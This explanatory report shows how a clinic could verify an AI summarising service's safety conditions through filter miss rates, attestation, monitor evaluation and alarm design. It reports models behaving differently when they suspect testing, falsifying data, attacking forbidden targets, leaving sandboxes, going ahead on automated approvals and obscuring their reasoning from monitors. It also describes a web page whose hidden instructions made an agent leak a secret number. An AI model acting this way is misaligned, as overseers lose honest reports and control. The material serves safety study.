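Better engineering won't remove the problem entirely, because a detector learns only from familiar examples, and any finite collection of letters fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Overlap, where the same letter could belong to either group, is one obstacle, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A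 Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning can be impossible even without it.

They also proved that learning is possible if the groups don't overlap and either lie at least a fixed distance apart or have probabilities that vary smoothly from one input to the next. Even then, it may be impossible to say in advance how many examples are enough, unless the spread of the familiar inputs has a known limit. For the clinic, a Swahili letter should be easy to detect because it is very different from the English discharge letters. A letter that gives doses in micrograms instead of milligrams is probably more dangerous, but it should be harder to detect because it is so similar to them.

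The firm therefore can't report that every letter was of a tested kind. It could report that 9 of today's 200 letters scored higher than 99% of the test letters. If the mix of letters hadn't changed, about two would score that high on an average day, and seven or more would do so on fewer than one day in 200. Nine is good evidence that the mix has changed, though none of the nine is certain to be a problem.

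### How much the filter misses

Nobody notices a filter's misses as they happen. Rereading the summaries that the filter passed would find few of them, because by the clinic's figures only about two in 1,000 still contain an error. A careful second reading of 300 would find 0.6 errors on average. The firm instead plants errors by changing a medicine or a dose in correct summaries, then counts how many the filter stops.

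Suppose the filter stops all 300 planted errors. The miss rate isn't necessarily zero, because a filter that misses a few could have been lucky. If it misses a share *p* of such errors, the chance that it stops all 300 is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

A filter with a miss rate of 1% or more would catch all 300 items less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%), so the firm can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For a test of *n* items with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*.

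| Planted errors | Missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 38 | 10% |
| 500 | 50 | 12.5% |

The bottom two rows apply to the clinic. Its condition allows the filter to miss at most 10% of at least 500 planted errors, so a filter that missed 50 of 500 would just pass. But the filter's true miss rate could then be as high as 12.5%. At that rate, the clinic would file 1.25 faulty summaries per 1,000 even with the filter always on, which is above its limit of 1.1. To be confident that the true rate is no more than 10%, the clinic should accept at most 38 misses in 500.

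These limits hold only for errors of the kind the firm planted. Suppose all 300 were wrong medicine names. If a fifth of the model's real errors are wrong doses, and the filter misses half of those, it misses about 10% of real errors despite its perfect score. Feng and colleagues' guard model, for example, missed 9% of familiar failures but 69% of unfamiliar ones. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, so 300 copies of one mistake under different patients' names provide little more evidence than a single item.

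In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend that AI developers publish the share of harmful behaviour that gets past their monitors, measured on a common set of scenarios, and list any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one in use. The clinic's firm could do the same on a small scale: "In September, version 3 missed 0 of 300 wrong names and 21 of 200 wrong doses. We have not tested it on omitted medicines." The clinic would then know to check more carefully for omitted medicines.

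### Whether the answer is right

A clinician would most like to know whether a summary is correct. No log can show that, but the firm can attach a confidence figure to each summary. It can calculate the figure from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask the model for a percentage, or run the request several times and see how often the answers agree.

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the results over many answers, so that about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right. But a calibrated figure can still be useless. The clinic's model handles 980 of 1,000 letters correctly, so a tool that marked every summary "98%" would be perfectly calibrated and wouldn't help anyone find the 20 bad ones. A test of a more useful tool, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

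| Confidence shown | Summaries | With an error | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9 | 99% |
| 90% | 100 | 11 | 89% |

Clinicians who took extra care with the 100 doubtful summaries, a tenth of the total, would be focusing on the group that contains more than half of the errors.

Somebody has to check 1,000 summaries by hand to produce this table, and the result holds only for letters similar to those checked. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, warns that unfamiliar inputs can lead models to make confident but wrong predictions. The confidence figure is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar letters, which are where the clinic most needs it.

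Recent evidence on models' own statements of confidence is patchy and not encouraging. Feng and colleagues also asked a language model to rate how certain it was about whether each conversation was acceptable, and treated low certainty as a warning. At the same false-alarm rate, this caught only 7% of the unfamiliar failures. Combining it with the guard model raised detection slightly, from 31% to 34%. The model was judging other conversations in this test, so its ratings of its own answers might be better or worse.

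Anthropic's November 2026 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In a biology exercise, the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The finding is qualitative, with no error rate, but it concerns one of the most capable models available.

Successive models can also differ greatly in how often they report a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task needs a web search but the search tool doesn't work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A confidence table made for one model may therefore be useless for the next.

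Printing "This summary is 98% likely to be correct" beside a summary would be misleading. The firm could instead state that, in its last check of 1,000 letters, 11 of the 20 errors were in summaries it had marked as doubtful.

### Whether the model behaves in use as it did in testing

A host can recognise a tester's requests, and so can the model itself. Researchers call the model's ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compiled 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of three leading companies outscored that company's older ones. The scores depend on how the models are asked,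 since a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to eight points. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied also distinguish tests from real use internally.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The easiest sign to count is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because the remarks were so frequent and Apollo had only three days for testing.

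Some recent results suggest that models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

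Anthropic has examined the internal workings of the same model, which it also sells as Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does little to estimate how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

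Other results point to a small effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past programming tasks with its models Astra and Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was 57%, so openly suspecting a test doesn't explain Astra's better result. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

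Part of the disagreement may come from studying different models. If peralice's result holds up, the effect was nearly absent in one version and large in the next, so studies that found little effect in older models can't rule it out in new ones.

The direction of the bias is uncertain too. A model might behave better in a test because somebody is watching, or worse because nothing in the test is real. The British institute UK AISI saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated security exercises, often after considering that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results overstate the danger. But in earlier real incidents, models from other companies overstepped their limits after wrongly calling parts of their surroundings simulated.

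Improving test scores are hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Over the same period, the models' suspicion of tests grew. Anthropic may have fixed the behaviour, the model may have become better at recognising the test, or both.

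A provider could report the results of the same test with and without a line announcing it, which peralice showed is easy to do. The clinic can also check live traffic without running a test. If the model still makes 20 errors per 1,000 letters and the filter stops 90% of them, the filter should correctly hold back about 18 summaries per 1,000, or roughly 80 a month. A count far from 80 would suggest that the model, the letters or the filter no longer behaves as it did in testing.

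### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually a second model, can read this text for signs of trouble. The text is useful only to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can fail to do so, each of which needs its own test.

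| How the reasoning misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that the model had already settled on | Add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra text to work out the answer, but the words don't describe that work | Alter or delete parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse |
| The choice or order of words carries a hidden code | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops |

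They examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none of the three reports a full set of such tests.

A monitor's success is a separate question from whether the reasoning is accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading hints that appealed to authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause. In a second experiment, on security flaws in code, they found internal signals that influenced the answers, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common label.

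OpenAI measures monitorability by changing something that affects a model's answer and asking a monitor to detect the influence. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. On such tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. This matters to clinics because hospital letters often quote what patients believe about their medicines.

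Astra can also shape its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5. A model that can do this on request might also be able to hide something from a monitor.

There is still a reasonable case for relying on written reasoning. Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning, and in several tests the gap largely closed when the models wrote at similar length. On the health questions, Astra acknowledged the influence of the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of hidden codes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) indicates that developers can sometimes train models to reason more briefly without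 this decline. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that its monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents involved in a hacking incident at the AI platform Hugging Face.

The evidence on both sides is consistent with a limited use of a model's written reasoning. A monitor that finds a plan to deceive gives good reason to stop the request, but the user learns much less when it finds nothing, especially if the reasoning is short or empty. A provider could honestly report the share of requests whose reasoning a monitor read, the number it flagged, and its miss rate on the current model, but could not honestly report that the model had no bad intentions.

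### Whether the reviewers are paying attention

The clinic's safety case relies on clinicians to catch half of the errors that get past the filter. Software can record that a clinician opened the letter, how long it stayed on screen, and when the clinician clicked "approve". These records can show that a review did not happen, for example when only four seconds were spent on a six-page letter, which is too short to compare it with its summary. But if the letter was on screen for three minutes, the clinician may have been reading it carefully or taking a phone call.

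The log should also confirm that a person was involved. In UK AISI's exercises, Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, Astra identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A record that shows only "permission requested, reply received" would look the same whether or not anyone had read the request. Requiring a personal login for each approval would help, though it wouldn't show what the person was thinking about.

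Planted errors come closest to measuring judgement. With the filter on every summary, two faulty summaries per 1,000 reach the clinicians, who must catch at least 45% of them to keep the clinic within its limit of 1.1 per 1,000. If they catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so the clinic can't tell whether they catch enough. If they keep catching half, the clinic needs about 270 planted errors to be confident that the true share is above 45%.

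Testing on that scale changes the work. Clinicians normally face about two faulty summaries in a five-day week. Spread over a month of working days, 270 planted errors would add 12 a day, about 30 times the natural number. Clinicians who find mistakes every hour probably read more carefully than those who almost never find one, so the test would overstate their usual attentiveness. Planting one error a day would disturb them less, but the test would take more than a year. The clinic would also have to remove every planted error before anyone files the summary.

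An honest report would state that a named clinician opened every letter, that 4% of approvals took less than 20 seconds, and that clinicians caught 52 of the last 100 planted errors. It would not state that clinicians had checked every summary.

### Sorting the clinic's ten conditions

The table sorts the clinic's conditions into four groups. A condition is "directly attestable" if hardware, software or a signed record can show whether it held.

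| Condition | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Directly attestable | A measured loading program can hash the model files |
| Numerical precision | Directly attestable | The measurements can cover the serving software and the file that sets the precision |
| Sampling settings | Directly attestable | A measured serving program can fix the settings at start-up or record the ones it applied |
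| System prompt | Directly attestable | Its hash matches the reference value or doesn't |
| Dose filter ran | Directly attestable | Each summary can carry a proof, and the clinic can count the summaries without one |
| Age of retrieved data | Directly attestable | The records system can sign the time at which it produced the medicines list |
| Logging | Directly attestable | The clinic can match signed, timestamped records against the summaries it received |
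| Filter miss rate | Statistically estimable | Planted errors give an upper limit, but only for the kinds planted |
| Tested document types | Measurable by proxy | Software can check length and language, but a score for unfamiliarity only suggests whether a letter is like the tested ones |
| Clinician review | Not measurable at present | Logs show presence and time, and planted errors show average performance, but nothing shows that a clinician compared this summary with its letter |

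Seven of the ten are in the top group only if the host and the firm cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI systems while they run. Commercial technology already supports 15 of them. The ratings assume a cooperative operator, and none of the 20 was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

Three of the six questions have no row of their own. Two of them are whether the answers are right and whether the model behaves as it did in testing. The clinic wants to conclude both from its conditions and its earlier tests, so listing either as a condition would assume what the safety case is supposed to prove. The third, about the model's written reasoning, has no row because no claim in the safety case depends on that reasoning.

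Publishing a proxy gives people a reason to improve the proxy instead of what it stands for. If the clinic publishes review times, a hurried clinician can leave the letter open while doing something else. If the firm's contract depends on catching planted errors, its engineers will be tempted to tune the filter to those errors. The damage can be worse when the proxy is based on a model's written reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that when developers penalise certain content in that reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. The published score would then improve as the monitor became less useful.

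Davies and Bearman therefore specify what developers should disclose but leave the choice of test open, partly to make gaming harder. This also makes results from different companies harder to compare. The clinic can prevent gaming more easily because it can publish the miss rate without publishing the test. If the clinic has someone outside the firm write the planted errors, keeps them secret and replaces them every month, the firm can't easily tune its filter to them.

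## Writing the report and acting on it

Before a clinician sees a summary, the clinic's software needs data on which conditions hold. The software firm reports nine of the ten conditions, relying on the host for two of them, the model version and the numerical precision. The clinic itself records the tenth, clinician review.

### A message with every summary

In this design, the firm attaches a message to each summary. The table shows three of the nine entries for a letter the clinic sent at 14:03, on an afternoon when two things had gone wrong.

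| Field | Dose filter | Numerical precision | Medicines list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Version 3 ran on at least 99% of summaries | The host runs the model at 16 bits, as in the tests | The list was at most 24 hours old when the model read it |
| Status | Met (199 of 200) | Unknown (no current statement from the host) | Not met (31 hours old) |
| Evidence type | Signed proofs, counted by the firm | Hardware attestation from the host | Time signed by the patient records system |
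| Time window | The 24 hours to 14:00 | The moment of this request | The moment of this request |
| Expiry | 14:15 | 13:50, already past | None, because it describes a past event |
| Scope | All summaries for this clinic, including second attempts | The server that handled this letter | This letter |
| Signature | The firm's, over the whole message | The firm's, with the host's signed statement attached | The firm's, over the whole message |

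The firm's signature also covers the clinic's nonce and hashes of the letter and summary, much as in Tsyrulnikov's receipts, so nobody can attach the message to a different summary.

The medicines list can be current for one patient and out of date for the next, so the firm reports its age for each request. Coverage is a rate, so it needs a time window. The window is the last 24 hours because, with a calendar day, one miss among the first 30 letters of the morning would put coverage at 96.7% and raise an alarm that the afternoon's letters would usually cancel. The coverage rate shows whether the filter is becoming unreliable, and the clinic also gets a proof for each filtered summary that shows whether that summary went through the filter.

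### Freshness and expiry

Web browsers have a similar problem with certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, because the issuer may have to revoke one early. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines OCSP, a protocol for checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Its responses have separate fields for when the status was last known to be correct, when the responder signed the response, and when newer information will be available. The clinic's message also needs to separate the time of the coverage count from the time of signing. If it contained only the time of signing, a count from the morning would look new each time the firm signed it.

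A host with thousands of customers may prefer an epoch ID to a separate nonce for every request. Birkholz and colleagues describe an epoch ID as an identifier that a distributor periodically sends to everyone. A statement containing the current identifier must be newer than that identifier. One statement can then serve all customers, and only the distributor needs a clock. However, an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old statements look current.

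The expiry time limits how long a broken reporting system can go unnoticed. The firm updates its coverage figure every five minutes and lets each figure expire after 15. Two lost updates in a row therefore cause no alarm, but a longer gap does.

How short the delay should be depends on how quickly bad answers accumulate. Suppose a service handles 50 requests a minute and a fault spoils 16% of the answers, the share of requests misrouted in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error. That makes eight bad answers a minute. An alert after six days (8,640 minutes) comes after

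50 × 0.16 × 8,640 ≈ 69,000

bad answers, while an alert after ten minutes comes after 80. At the clinic's 200 letters a day, the same fault would spoil 192 summaries in six days but, on average, less than one in ten minutes. Shortening the time to alert from ten minutes to one would save the busy service another 72 bad answers and make almost no difference to the clinic.

### Why "unknown" needs its own status

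*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes four levels for each statement a checker makes about a system: affirming, warning, contraindicated (the system is untrustworthy in this respect) and none. If the evidence is insufficient, the recipient should act as if the checker had made no statement. A separate code under "none" means that the checker malfunctioned.

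An OCSP response gives a certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown. The browser should reject a revoked certificate but can ask another source about an unknown one. Similarly, when the precision is unknown, the firm can ask the host again and may get an answer within seconds.

If the message allowed only "met" and "not met", the firm would have to report unknown conditions as one or the other. If it reported them as "met", any fault that also stopped the reporting would look as if the condition had been met. The setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms was such a fault, since it turned off both the blocking and the log. If the firm reported unknown conditions as "not met", engineers would search for a compressed model when the problem was a broken network connection.

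The clinic's message has no "warning" status. Voit and colleagues recommend including only statuses that could change the recipient's decision, and the clinic has no rule for handling a warning differently from "met".

They also recommend keeping the number of statements small, partly because different checkers would otherwise choose to support different ones. Errors in the entries are another reason. If a message has ten entries, each correct 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

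0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

At 200 summaries a day, about 19 would arrive with at least one wrong entry. With 20 entries, the chance of a fully correct message falls to 82%. For 99% of ten-entry messages to be fully correct, each entry would have to be correct 99.9% of the time. In practice, errors tend to occur together, because one faulty clock can make every entry that contains a time wrong. Fewer messages would then have errors, but those messages would have several.

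### Passing on a supplier's report

The firm's entry for the precision can be no better than the host's statement. When an entry depends on several statements, the simplest rule is to mark it "not met" if any of them is "not met", and otherwise "unknown" if any is "unknown". Voit and colleagues apply a similar rule to data that a system receives from others. A checker may affirm such data only if every essential source has passed a check without warnings or gaps.

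The combined entry takes the earliest expiry time among its parts. The firm must also keep the host's original times. If it replaced the 13:35 on the host's statement with its own time, the precision check would appear to the clinic to be from 14:03. Voit and colleagues list a related unresolved problem, which is how to show freshness when one checker combines the results of several.

If the firm attaches the host's signed statement, the clinic can check it without trusting the firm's summary. But the clinic also learns which host the firm uses, and perhaps which hardware. A firm that wants to keep this confidential can have an auditor check the host's statements and sign the result, but then the clinic has to trust the auditor.

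### What to withhold

An outsider gains little from knowing that the dose filter is down, so the firm can report its failure immediately. But if a filter that blocks help with biological weapons stopped working on one route, a live public notice would show attackers when and where to try. Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn that knowing a device runs weak firmware helps an attacker choose a target.

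| Approach | What customers learn | What attackers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed notice | Full details after the repair | A gap that no longer exists | Customers can't act while the fault lasts |
| Coarse status | That some safeguard is impaired now | That probing may be worthwhile | Customers don't know which answers to distrust |
| Disclosure to a trusted third party | That party's signed verdict | Nothing, unless the party leaks it | Somebody has to be ready to act at any hour |

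Delayed notice works well for customers who want to recheck past answers, but the delay needs a fixed limit. Without one, a provider could postpone the notice by postponing the repair. A coarse status such as "impaired" reveals less if it has many possible causes, most of them harmless. If it were used only when the weapons filter was down, it would be as useful to an attacker as the full notice.

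When a fault is dangerous, a provider could give a third party full details immediately and notify the public after the repair. The third party could then confirm that the delay was justified. If the provider refuses all requests on a route whose filter has failed, a public notice gives attackers little help, because they can't reach an unfiltered model through that route.

Detailed settings can also be trade secrets. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proposes that providers sign timestamped hashes of the model, the sampling settings, the serving code and any policy that steers answers. Customers could see when something changed, but only authorised auditors could read the settings. A plain hash doesn't hide a setting with few possible values, though. If the temperature can be anything from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, an outsider can hash all 21 values and see which one matches.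 The provider therefore has to add a long random number before hashing and reveal that number only to the auditors.

Status checks can also expose users' activity. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) explains that it did so mainly because every query revealed to the issuer which website somebody was visiting. Let's Encrypt now reports revoked certificates only in published lists. If the clinic's software queried an outside checker about every letter, the queries would reveal when and how often the clinic used the tool. Attaching the message to the summary avoids this.

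### What the provider needs to know about its users

Providers also want information from users, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic soon announced a softer rule that would let companies with strict retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

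OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a form of coarse status reporting. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share more, for example to appeal a decision. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI retains them for manual review and reporting.

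Even coarse alerts can leak information if there are enough of them. With eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert could carry up to five bits. A thousand alerts could then carry up to 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of text if somebody designed the signals to leak it. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that this accumulation is still an open problem.

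Their paper, from November 2026, proposes showing users exactly what the provider learns about them. It concerns services that run inside a TEE, so that the provider can't read users' prompts. Such a service still has to send some information out, for example when an agent searches the web or the provider investigates a fault. Under the paper's principle, "confine or declare", user data stays inside by default and may leave only after the service has recorded the disclosure. The system, CORDE, works in four steps:

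1. The program labels everything that it derives from a user's data, including summaries and search queries, with that user's identity.
2. Before anything leaves, the program sends a declaration to a ledger in a separate TEE. The declaration contains the user, the exact contents, the recipient and a reason.
3. The program releases the data only after the ledger confirms that it has stored the declaration.
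4. The user can later retrieve all of their declarations. The ledger numbers them consecutively and signs the latest number, so a missing one leaves a visible gap.

A dishonest provider could run two genuine ledgers, recording disclosures in one and showing users the other. To prevent this, the user's software checks which ledger the service uses before sending any data, and later accepts records only from that ledger.

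In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to share the number with external services. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to put the number into a second web request and not mention the request. The agent obeyed and answered with only the opening hours. The declaration showed the full web address, including the number. The user reported the problem without revealing the number, and a second agent inside the TEE read the conversation and traced the leak to the web page. The second agent left the number out of its report to the provider, which the user could also inspect.

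The declarations added little time. Across 723 tasks on a benchmark for agents, the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. The comparison system also ran in a TEE, so these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools matched a declaration.

CORDE makes leaks visible but doesn't prevent them. A provider could declare a coded message that the user can't interpret, though Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider would avoid leaving such evidence. A severe ledger failure can also make past declarations irretrievable. The stated reason for a declaration may not help much. In the demonstration it was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would also be true of a harmless request, so the user had to read the contents to find the leak. Few people will do that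 with more than 18 declarations per task, so users will need software that searches the records for names or numbers they want to protect.

### The recipient's checks

The clinic's software should first establish that the message is genuine and current, and only then look at the statuses. Santesson and colleagues list six checks for a certificate response, and Voit and colleagues give a similar procedure for attestation results. Adapted to the clinic, the order is:

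1. Confirm that the nonce and the hashes match the letter the clinic sent and the summary it received.
2. Check the firm's signature, and the host's on any attached statement.
3. Confirm that each signer is entitled to make the statement. The host may vouch for the precision, for example, but not for the dose filter.
4. Compare the times with the clinic's own limits, and treat expired entries as unknown.
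5. Go through the clinic's own list of conditions, and treat any that the message omits as unknown.
6. Reject statements that the evidence can't support, such as a claim about the GPU based on a report from the main processor.
7. Compare hashes and settings with the reference values, and apply the clinic's rule for each condition.

If either of the first two checks fails for the message itself, the software should treat all nine entries as unknown. A bad signature leaves the clinic with no evidence of whether the filter was on or off. The software should also ignore unsigned error messages. OCSP responders don't sign their error messages, so anyone able to alter network traffic could forge a "try later" response.

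The list in step 5 has to come from the clinic. If the software checked only the entries in the message, the firm could hide a failed condition by leaving it out.

The reference values also need a separate source. The firm recorded the hashes of model A and substitute B during its own tests, and the clinic can get the approved list from the firm when they sign the contract. A new value should never arrive in the same message as the evidence it will be used to check. The host can announce the new hash before a planned update. The firm then tests the new model, adds its hash to the list, accepts both versions while the host updates its servers, and removes the old hash afterward. If an unannounced hash appears, the condition has failed.

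Shiina and colleagues' design doesn't cover how reference values are published, but they suggest a public log like the one Apple uses for Private Cloud Compute. Such a log makes it hard for a host to give different customers different lists unnoticed.

### Stop, fall back or continue

Under OCSP, as in remote attestation, the recipient's software should withhold trust until it has an answer. But according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), when a check failed because of a network error, browsers ignored the failure and loaded the page.

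They had practical reasons. Hotel and airport networks often block all other traffic until a visitor signs in, and the sign-in page may itself need a certificate check. An outage at one certificate issuer could also have made many websites unreachable. But an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the check as well. The article compares this to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because the check works except when someone needs it. Chrome's developers decided instead to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker who wants to hide a revocation from a browser then has to block its updates continuously from the moment the certificate is revoked.

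Continuing without a report is therefore easier to justify when the concern is accidents rather than attacks. It is also easier to justify for a browser, which has no other way to show the page, than for a clinician, who can always read the original letter.

| What the clinic's software finds | Action |
|---|---|
| An untested model wrote the summary | Stop. Hold back all summaries until the firm has found the cause |
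| The dose filter did not run on this summary | Fall back. A clinician works from the original letter |
| The medicines list is 31 hours old | Fall back. Fetch a new list and produce the summary again |
| The precision is unknown, or there is no message | Hold the summary and ask again for up to 15 minutes, then have a clinician work from the letter |
| The log entry took 90 seconds instead of 60 | Continue, and tell the firm |

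The untested model requires a complete stop because later summaries will probably have the same problem. A skipped filter may affect only one letter, and a late log entry doesn't make the summary less accurate.

The clinic also needs enough staff time for its fallback. If it receives 25 letters an hour and working from the original takes three extra minutes per letter, an hour without reports adds 75 minutes of work, and a whole day adds ten hours. If the clinic doesn't have that time, its staff will be tempted to ignore missing reports, as the browsers did.

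### When most alarms are false

The clinic's rules work only if people respond to alarms, and they may stop responding if most alarms are false. Suppose a fault is present in 0.1% of hours, the monitor detects it 90% of the time, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Of 100,000 hours, 100 would have a fault and 99,900 would not, so the monitor would raise about 90 true alarms and 999 false ones.

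| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 90 |
| No fault | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. Staff would typically get about seven false alarms a month and a real one roughly every six or seven weeks.

Hospitals have much experience with this problem. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80% of which require no clinical intervention. After enough of these, staff become less sensitive to alarms and respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored, delayed or switched off 58% of alarms without dealing with the cause. A training manual reduced the share only from 61% to 53%.

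*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found an average fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses for whom fewer than 30% of alarms were false or needed no action, and 35.4 among those for whom more than 70% were. In the calculation above, 92% of alarms are false, which falls in the higher range. The study collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show that the alarms caused the fatigue.

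Clinicians also override many warnings from prescribing software. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm.

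The clinic can raise the share of alarms that are real above 8% by checking again before it alerts anyone. If two independent checks must both find the fault, they detect it 81% of the time and raise a false alarm in 0.01% of normal hours. About 89% of alarms are then real, but the monitor misses 19 of the 100 faults instead of 10. The improvement will be smaller if the same harmless cause, such as an unusual batch of letters, triggers both checks. A second check is most useful for statistical measures such as unfamiliarity scores. A hash almost never differs by chance, so the clinic can act on a mismatch immediately.

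An alarm should also require an action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes the standard definition for medical equipment, under which an alarm is actionable if somebody is expected to intervene within a set time. By that definition, a late log entry should go in a daily list for the firm rather than interrupt a clinician.

Software can often carry out the action itself. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compared three levels of alert at one hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the alert's wording and force can't explain the whole difference. Even so, a reminder people can ignore is a poor way to enforce a condition the safety case depends on. If the dose filter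 didn't run, the clinic's software should hold back the summary instead of showing a yellow icon beside it.

### Too much trust in a green light

People can also rely too heavily on a reassuring signal. In the example above, faults are so rare that a lamp that always showed green would be right in 99.9% of hours. So staff who have seen the lamp correctly show green for months have learned almost nothing about whether the monitor works.

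A positive status can also mean less than its name suggests. In OCSP, "good" means at minimum that the issuer hasn't revoked a current certificate with that number, but the issuer may never have issued one. Similarly, a clinician who saw "All conditions met" might conclude that the summary was correct, although the filter can run on every summary and still miss one error in ten.

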